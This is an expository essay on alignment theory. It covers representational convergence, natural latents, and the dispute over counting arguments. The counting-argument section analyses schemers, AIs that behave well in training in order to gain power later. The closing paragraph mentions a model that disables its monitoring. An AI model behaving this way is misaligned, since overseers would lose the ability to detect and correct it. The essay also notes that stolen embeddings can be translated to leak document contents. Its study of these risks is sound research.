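A *representation* is a function that turns each input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers compare two networks' representations by looking at how similar the inputs are to one another in each network. They don't compare the vectors entry by entry, because the networks may use different coordinates. Suppose one network represents a dog as (1, 0) and a wolf as (0.8, 0.6), while another represents them as (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). No entry matches, but the second pair is the first pair rotated by 90 degrees, so the dot product of dog and wolf (multiply corresponding entries and add the results) is 0.8 in both networks.

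*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is the most common measure in this debate. For each input, researchers find the k nearest inputs in each model's representation space and calculate the fraction of the k that both models share. They then average this fraction over all inputs. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use captioned pictures, giving the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model. The example below uses six captioned pictures and k = 1.

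| Picture | Nearest for the vision model | Nearest for the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | Cat | 0 |
| Wolf | Dog | Dog | 1 |
| Cat | Dog | Dog | 1 |
| Car | Taxi | Taxi | 1 |
| Taxi | Car | Bus | 0 |
| Bus | Taxi | Taxi | 1 |

The score is 4/6, or 0.67. With k = 2, each animal's neighbours in both models are the other two animals, and each vehicle's neighbours are the other two vehicles, so the score rises to 1. It no longer shows that the models differ on whether a dog is more like a wolf or a cat. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of pictures. That is 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2.

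### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data with different objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and text correspond to those shadows.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, scoring each pair by the average fraction of ten nearest neighbours they shared. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by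 chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 showed strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer possible representations. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

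They also proved convergence in an idealized world, where each event has exactly one picture and one word. A *contrastive* learner there learns to tell observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, its best representation makes the dot product of two vectors equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

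If thunder and lightning each have a probability of 0.1, and the probability that they occur together is 0.05, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 5, or about 1.6. If pictures and words both matched events one to one, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the dot products. Real pictures and words don't match events this way. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and hard to photograph.

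*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models agree across modalities but rejects the Platonic explanation as unclear. The probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. In the idealized world, they converge to the table of pointwise mutual information values. Huh and colleagues found something similar for colours, which had roughly the same layout whether it was computed from co-occurrences in images or in text.

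### Translating without paired examples

If two models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to line up their vectors without knowing which text each vector came from. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn a passage of text into a single vector. They trained a program, vec2vec, on vectors from two models that had been given different texts. It learns a translation that meets three main conditions: the translated vectors resemble the target model's own, translating there and back returns the original, and similarities between pairs of texts stay the same.

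They tested it by translating a vector and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one.

| From | To | Correct after translation | Correct without translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | GTR | 91% | 0% |
| GTR | Granite | 99% | 0% |
| GTE | Stella | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP | Granite | 72% | not applicable |
| GTE | CLIP | 0% | not applicable |

GTE and Stella were both built on a model called BERT, so their vectors were compatible from the start. The first two rows are much better evidence of convergence, because those models have different origins. CLIP learned partly from images, and translations to and from it were much weaker. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia text, and its accuracy in translating from GTE to GTR fell to 12 percent on medical records. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several runs.

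Even so, the method could hardly work unless text models shared much of their geometry. This shared geometry creates a security problem, because someone who steals a database of vectors can translate them and recover information about the documents they represent. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues extracted information from as many as 80 percent of a sample of company emails.

### Chance levels and larger datasets

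Similarity scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. First, some measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities, give higher chance scores when the vectors have more dimensions. Second, researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs, while two with 60 layers each have 3,600, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

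Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that each goes with a random picture, recalculate the best score, and repeat many times. If τ is the score that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceed, a raw score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

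In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested how the score changes when there are more pictures to choose from. A vision model and a language model scored 0.135 for k = 10 with 1,024 captioned images, but only 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger dataset alone didn't cause the drop. A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, but identical representations would agree however many pictures there were.

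The score held steady when k stayed at 1 percent of the pictures as the dataset grew. The ten nearest of 1,024 pictures are also about 1 percent, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement in earlier studies was agreement on broad categories, like the k = 2 score in the table of animals and vehicles. On a million images with k = 10, stronger language models no longer agreed better with the vision model than weaker ones did.

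They also tried to separate coarse from fine agreement on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the two models' lists of pairwise distances. Over all pairs of photographs, the correlation was only 51 to 58 percent of that between two vision models, and captions longer than about 250 words didn't raise it. But it reached 77 to 85 percent within single categories and about 84 percent between category averages. These figures don't show that the disagreement is concentrated within categories, so the evidence from larger datasets is stronger.

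### Neighbours, distances and newer models

The two measures that Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* As a global measure that ignores distances, they counted the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the points. Agreement on these links generally grew with capability, as agreement on neighbours did. Both trends weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

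The result supports their view that models agree on which inputs go together more than on how far apart they are. It is less convincing as evidence of global agreement, because the tree includes every point's link to its nearest neighbour, and these local links make up at least half of the tree's links.

Language models also represent fine distinctions differently from one another. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models using a single correlation measure that can give more weight to nearby sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences and about 0.10 among the nearest 0.5% of pairs. Some of this drop is expected, because a little noise lowers the correlation more among pairs whose distances are nearly equal.

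Koepke and colleagues also checked whether Huh and colleagues' straight line holds for newer language models. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than guessing their average. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attributed this to the captions. In November 2026, they reported a correlation of 0.46 between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model on the Wikipedia images, but 0.66 on images with careful, detailed captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after a model cut those captions to a tenth of their length, so detail alone doesn't explain the difference. Skill at a mathematics test had no significant correlation with agreement.

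Agreement was also higher with the better captions, at above 0.3, which is twice the best score from 2024. Agreement between models of the same kind was about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pictures and k = 10, so their results measure coarse agreement and don't resolve the objection from larger datasets.

### Proofs of convergence in simpler models

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, proved complete convergence for a type of deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. Two such networks with different widths and depths, trained on different data, learn the same representation in every pair of layers, up to a rotation. Equally accurate networks can have different representations, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answer as multiplying by 1 and then by 6, but a different number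 in between. Most of the equally accurate solutions don't match, but the networks reach one that does because of a bias in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network after each small random batch of data.

Huh and colleagues' explanations don't account for this result. As *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) points out, the competing solutions compute the same function, so they are equally simple and need the same capacity. Ziyin and Chuang list at least six ways the convergence can fail.

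An older line of work asks when data determine a model's hidden variables, which statisticians call *identifiability*. Huh and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues about models that give answer y to input x with a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) and g(y) are vectors. Most language models have this form. For any two answers,

log [p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂))

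If two models always give the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both. When f(x) has 100 entries, 100 sufficiently different pairs of answers give 100 linear equations, which determine one model's f(x) from the other's. So the two representations are the same up to a linear transformation. But a linear transformation can stretch some directions more than others and so change which inputs are neighbours. Two models could therefore satisfy this theorem and still have a low overlap score.

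Roland Zimmermann and colleagues proved, also in 2021, that contrastive learning can recover the variables that generated the data, up to a rotation or reflection, if those variables follow certain distributions. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the Platonic hypothesis in this form, with one hidden space that generates every kind of data and learning that reverses the process. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), the common source is a grammar. The paper's artificial languages share the grammar's upper rules and differ in the lower ones, which makes the model simple enough to solve exactly. In all these models, the theorist decides in advance what the learners have in common, which is still an open question for learners trained on photographs and captions.

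### Natural latents

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the claim, quoted in *Natural Abstraction*, that "our physical world abstracts well". This means that a short summary usually captures what matters about a system from far away, such as the temperature of a gas rather than the position of every molecule. Wentworth also hypothesizes that people typically use these summaries as concepts, and that a wide variety of other minds would learn approximately the same ones.

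Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one agent's concepts must translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. A latent can meet two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to work out the latent.

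A latent that meets both conditions is *natural*. Suppose two cameras film a street lamp from opposite sides, and each also records passers-by outside the other's view. Whether the lamp is on is a natural latent, because you can tell from either recording and the two recordings have nothing else in common.

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's determines Alice's. Alice's latent can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂, and the two answers always agree. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Alice's latent is fixed once Bob's is known. Bob may think in terms of electric current, or also keep track of the passers-by, but his latent still determines whether the lamp is on.

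Alice's latent is guaranteed to be recoverable from Bob's only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either one, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Let ε₁ be the error in mediation for Bob's latent, and ε₂ the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one observation. The uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is then at most

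ε₁ + 2ε₂

In their example, someone flips a coin, whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, in two batches of 1,000. Alice's latent is whether heads outnumbered tails in the first batch, and Bob's is the bias. Mediation holds exactly. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, except when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6 percent of the time. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, so Bob's latent determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits.

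A natural latent doesn't always exist. Two sisters' heights are correlated, but neither height is enough to work out what they have in common. The theorem also requires the agents to make the same predictions, and near agreement isn't enough. Wentworth's 2024 post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust to Tiny Mixtures* showed that two agents' predictions can be extremely close in KL divergence while their natural latents contain different information. One commenter doubted that agents trained on somewhat different datasets would differ in this way.

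### Why shared concepts would help, and what they leave out

Alignment researchers usually have to study each new model from scratch. If models represent things the same way, a deception detector built on one model could work on the next after a simple change of coordinates. People could also use their own concepts to refer to things inside a model. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes a plan to find the parts of an AI that act like a utility function and replace them with "user values", expressed in the AI's existing concepts.

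Convergence on the same representations would not make an AI care about human values. A burglar and a homeowner have the same concept of a locked door but want different things from it. The orthogonality thesis likewise allows for a paperclip maximizer that understands human welfare well. Shared concepts would make it easier to specify a goal, but developers would still need a way to make the AI pursue it.

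The agreement may also be too coarse for distinctions developers need, such as between informing someone and manipulating them, or between a correct proof and a persuasive one. These are close neighbours, and the studies with larger datasets and nearby sentences found the least agreement among close neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity scores can't establish what a representation is about. If a pattern in a model appears whenever a statement is false, it might stand for "false" or for "what people would call false", and the model's similarity score with another model could be the same either way. The difference would matter a great deal for statements that people wrongly believe.

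### Applying the six steps to the Platonic hypothesis

The Platonic hypothesis passes step 1 if "converging" means that some similarity score rises toward its maximum as models become more capable. Step 2 is harder because the answer depends on the measure, the size of the neighbourhood and the captions. Someone who chose these after seeing the results could nearly always find a version that holds. The hypothesis fails step 3 because moving from photographs to videos changes the models and the data, but there is no formula to rewrite. The PMI result has a formula, but it applies only to the idealized world.

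The convergence hypothesis does better at step 4 than most slogans. Huh and colleagues wrote that convergence might let people map between domains without paired data, a year before Jha and colleagues did this for text models. At step 5, the straight line failed for newer models and researchers blamed the captions, which was reasonable because Herbst and colleagues then tested that explanation. A harder test would fix the vision model, use detailed captions for a million images, and keep k at 10. If more capable language models scored no higher, that would count against convergence on anything finer than broad categories. Koepke and colleagues have already found no trend on a million images with ordinary captions.

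At step 6, Koepke and colleagues complain that people usually cite the hypothesis in its broad form and leave out the conditions of the original experiments. As of December 2026, that broad form is a slogan. The line relating skill at language to agreement with vision models is a fitted regularity that has extrapolated poorly.

### Applying them to natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's result is a theorem with fixed premises. It passes steps 1 and 2 on paper. Like Tarsney's theorems about power, it does not pass step 3, because applying it to temperature or to the bias of a coin only means checking its premises. On step 4, few people would have guessed that only natural latents guarantee translation.

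Other people do work with the mathematics. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik, Leon and Lawrence formally proved several of Wentworth's earlier results and criticized the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. Alfred and Jeremy report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they spent about 20 hours on a published proof of a related conjecture and found a fatal flaw. A new proof followed a year later. This is careful checking, but step 6 requires new versions and calculations.

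An experiment could refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, though not the theorem. Researchers could train many different networks to predict one part of a simulated gas from another, then try to read the temperature off each network's vectors. If several networks predicted equally well but the temperature was missing from some of them, that would count against the hypothesis. By the theorem, those networks must be making different predictions or using internal variables that don't account for everything the two parts of the gas have in common. A gas is an easy case because physicists already know which summary to look for. For a concept such as honesty, researchers would first have to say what X₁ and X₂ are.

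## What to do with a candidate that falls short

If a candidate fails at one of the six steps, the researcher can add premises and claim less, replace it with a measured law, keep it but call it a heuristic, or stop using it.

Adding premises makes sense when a claim has a usable form but too little content. Thorstad and Gallow both want arguments about power-seeking to start from more substantive premises. Krakovna and Kramar supplied one when they replaced "most reward functions" with "most reward functions that fit the agent's training". A narrower claim is easier to refute, and when it fails, people can see which premise is responsible. But if researchers have to add another premise for every new case after they know the result, they are only protecting the claim from counterexamples and should have dropped it.

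A measured law provides numbers instead of an explanation. A developer with some gold scores can use Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to estimate when to stop optimizing a proxy, which nobody can work out from Strathern's sentence. Choosing a measured law was a mistake if its constants need refitting for every new model, or if the researcher measured something easy instead of what people were worried about.

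Some claims are worth keeping as reminders. Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law make a reasonable checklist for anyone about to train on a proxy, even if nobody derives anything from them. The checklist fails if it never changes what anyone does, and it becomes harmful if people start citing it as evidence for a conclusion.

Dropping a candidate frees time and removes a source of false confidence. Turner has more or less dropped his power-seeking theorems as a guide to AI risk. The danger is dropping a candidate too early, as physicists would have done if they had thrown out Balmer's formula because nobody could derive it. If colleagues keep reinventing a dropped idea under other names, or start making the mistakes it used to prevent, it was probably worth keeping.

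### How slogans pass for results

Researchers may not notice that they have a choice to make, because a slogan can look like a result, sometimes because of its name. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about programmers who called the main loop of a program "understand". He suggested they call it G0034 to see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding.

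Turner (2024) made the same complaint about alignment research in *Dreams of AI alignment*. The edited version, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, gives his full list of suspect terms, which includes "reward", "agent", "optimal", "utility" and "power-seeking", a term in the titles of his own papers. In training, reward is a number that helps determine how the network's parameters change, but the word suggests something the system finds attractive. He recommends replacing such words with longer, more neutral descriptions, at least in private thought.

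His own theorems show why this can help. If we replace "power" with "the average value of the best policy over many reward functions", the result is still true and interesting, but nobody would mistake it for a forecast that AI will take over. Similarly, we can delete the symbols from a paper to see whether they add anything to the argument.

Turner also wrote that much of the case for accidental harm from AI comes down to "a set of subtle word games". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the discussion that many terms mislead and that many arguments for AI risk are poor, but he denied that the better arguments depend on wording. He thought Ajeya Cotra's argument about systems that learn to pursue reward, for example, would stand if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner answered that a substantial part of that argument depends on the word,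 though he said he had not meant his essay to establish the broader claim. He also accepted that some of the terms are useful and that his replacements are too long for conversation.

Another commenter proposed policing arguments instead of language. If a loaded word has led to a bad inference, a critic should be able to unpack the word and point to the mistake. This seems fairer than assuming that everyone who says "reward" is confused, but it gives the critic more work. John Wentworth doubted that definitions help much, because people's definitions often don't match how they use a word. He asked for a typical example instead. If someone claims that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world", the example might be an AI that wants as many left shoes as possible and so uses every available resource to make them. A critic can then ask whether anything like current AI would "want"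 shoes in that way.

Arguments also lose detail as they spread. One researcher in the discussion blamed recruitment, in which very junior people have little time to explain the field to even more junior ones, so they pass on the analogies without the qualifications. In this researcher's experience, senior people were much less confused.

### The dispute over counting arguments

A *schemer* is an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for expecting schemers. The argument is that an AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, while a well-behaved AI needs a fairly specific goal. Schemers would therefore outnumber well-behaved models among the possible models that earn high reward, so training would probably produce a schemer.

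Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. More of the possible networks memorize their training data than generalize from it, so by the same reasoning training should produce memorizers. It usually doesn't, as Turner's example of four-digit addition showed, even though training can reach bad networks. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53 percent on a test where guessing scores 50. Ordinary training ended close to these networks but produced one that scored 98.5 percent.

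Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

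Carlsmith replied that he puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument, which he admits is not very rigorous. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so without evidence about what training favours, the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know is that Bob ate out. It seems sensible to guess that he ate Chinese food. That guess wouldn't change much if we learned that Bob played golf last week, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. Carlsmith concedes that evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh any count.

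In the restaurant example, if Bob is equally likely to choose any restaurant, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91 percent. But if he is 20 times as likely to choose each Mexican restaurant as each of the others, the chance that he ate Mexican food is 67 percent. The number of restaurants of each kind still matters, but we have to multiply it by a weight for how likely Bob is to choose each one.

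In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the programs that compute them. He accepted that some people make the simple argument they attack, but said that he doesn't. Suppose programs are 20 bits long, and a program that draws a straight line through the data needs only five of them. The other 15 bits can be anything, so 32,768 programs draw the line. If memorizing the data in one particular way takes 18 bits, only four programs do it. Even 1,000 ways to memorize the data would account for only 4,000 programs, about an eighth as many as the single function that draws the line.

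This answers the parody of the counting argument, but it doesn't show that schemers would be favored. Critics replied that training a neural network is not a search over programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that he had used the formalism to expose a mathematical error, and that it was not his real reason for expecting schemers.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a weighting that is closer to neural networks. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning. Compare a simple but misaligned solution U with a more complicated, aligned solution V. After n training examples, the logarithm of the odds of U over V is roughly

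n(L_V − L_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) log n

Here L is a solution's average loss, and λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures its complexity. If the aligned solution's loss is lower by 0.01 but its λ is higher by 10, the log odds of the misaligned solution over the aligned one are 10 log n − 0.01n. The misaligned solution is favoured until n reaches about 9,100, and the aligned one after that. Counting goals could not reveal this reversal. But ordinary training may not follow the Bayesian odds. Applying the formula to scheming would also require estimates of L and λ for a schemer.

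Belrose and Pope are right that "there are more schemers" does not imply "training will probably produce a schemer". They estimate the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, but that estimate needs more support than the parody gives it. A schemer would also do well on new problems like those in training, so good generalization doesn't rule it out. They give other reasons, such as networks' tendency to learn functions that change little when their inputs change, but leave the full case for a later post. Belrose also clarified that they had not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

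*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes the middle position that counts are some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they reflect how developers train real systems. One critic replied that friendly goals are rare under almost any description of the space of goals. The author answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. Nobody knows whether training can favour friendly goals as reliably as evolution favoured legs.

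### Whether alignment should look for laws at all

People who want shared formulas often point to fields that have them, such as computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Readers of a new paper in that field can recognize a proof of a lower bound and know what it adds without looking at who wrote it, while readers of a new alignment post often have to guess where it fits from the author's name and a few keywords. Shared formulas would let researchers check and extend one another's work. They might also matter more in alignment than in other sciences, because researchers can't yet test a method on systems more capable than today's. For now, they can only compare the assumptions behind their methods, which is easier when those assumptions are written in the same form.

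The alignment researcher Adam Shimi worries about settling on one paradigm too early. A paradigm built around a single concept, such as agency, might take decades or centuries to mature, which may be too long. A paradigm built around a fixed statement of the problem would allow faster progress, but possibly on the wrong problem. He prefers to split "make AIs well-behaved" into three kinds of work: clarifying which AIs we mean, clarifying what "well-behaved" means, and finding solutions given partial answers to both. Several paradigms could then exist side by side. One commenter said this was itself an attempt to make the field paradigmatic, and Shimi largely agreed. Another commenter doubted that anyone was pushing for a single paradigm, and Shimi could cite only private conversations as evidence. Kuhn would probably have shared Shimi's worry, given what he wrote about social scientists who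 tried to impose agreement on fundamentals.

Others doubt that Kuhn's categories fit. Physicists want to explain nature and can disagree about what counts as an explanation, whereas alignment researchers want to build a powerful AI that is good for people and disagree mainly about how to do it. A theory of such systems may also turn out more like biology than physics, with many mechanisms and few elegant laws. In engineering, rival approaches can coexist easily because each guides the building of something different, as with cars and locomotives. These are good reasons not to judge alignment by whether it resembles physics, but weaker reasons to do without formulas, since engineers use f = ma to design both cars and locomotives.

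On the engineering view, developers can make a system safe by testing it and writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A carmaker has to show that its car works in rain and on bad roads, but not under water, and it doesn't need a general theory of vehicles to show this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes a compatible principle from safety-critical fields, that a safety claim needs stronger evidence the worse and less reversible a failure would be. An assistant that recommends films would need much less evidence than an agent that runs a power station. A team can apply this rule today, whichever general theories turn out to be true.

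A general-purpose AI will face conditions that nobody tested, some of which it may bring about itself. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that two networks can perform equally well in training but work differently inside, and so behave differently in new situations. They conclude that testing isn't enough and that alignment needs a mathematical science of how training data shapes a network's internal structure. A safety case therefore needs some basis for extrapolating beyond its tests, though a well-tested formula fitted to data might be enough for a limited use.

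*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about getting more than that. It notes that steam engines came before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before a good theory of flight. That history also supports the engineers, since people built both without the theory. But unlike with most things scientists study, researchers already know the exact equations of neural network training and can record every weight at every step, so the obstacle is complexity rather than missing information. Simon and colleagues see a "learning mechanics" emerging from exactly solvable networks, limits such as infinite width, and measured laws such as scaling laws, which they compare to Kepler's and Ohm's. They expect it to help with safety, partly because governments find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

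*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) proposes that researchers learn to predict a model's safety properties from early signs in training, much as scaling laws predict loss. They would then intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design training that guarantees the properties they want. Such a theory could explain how training produces goals, which the power-seeking theorems do not. However, Simon and colleagues favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case, and a model that disables its monitoring once in a million tasks behaves almost the same on average as one that never does.
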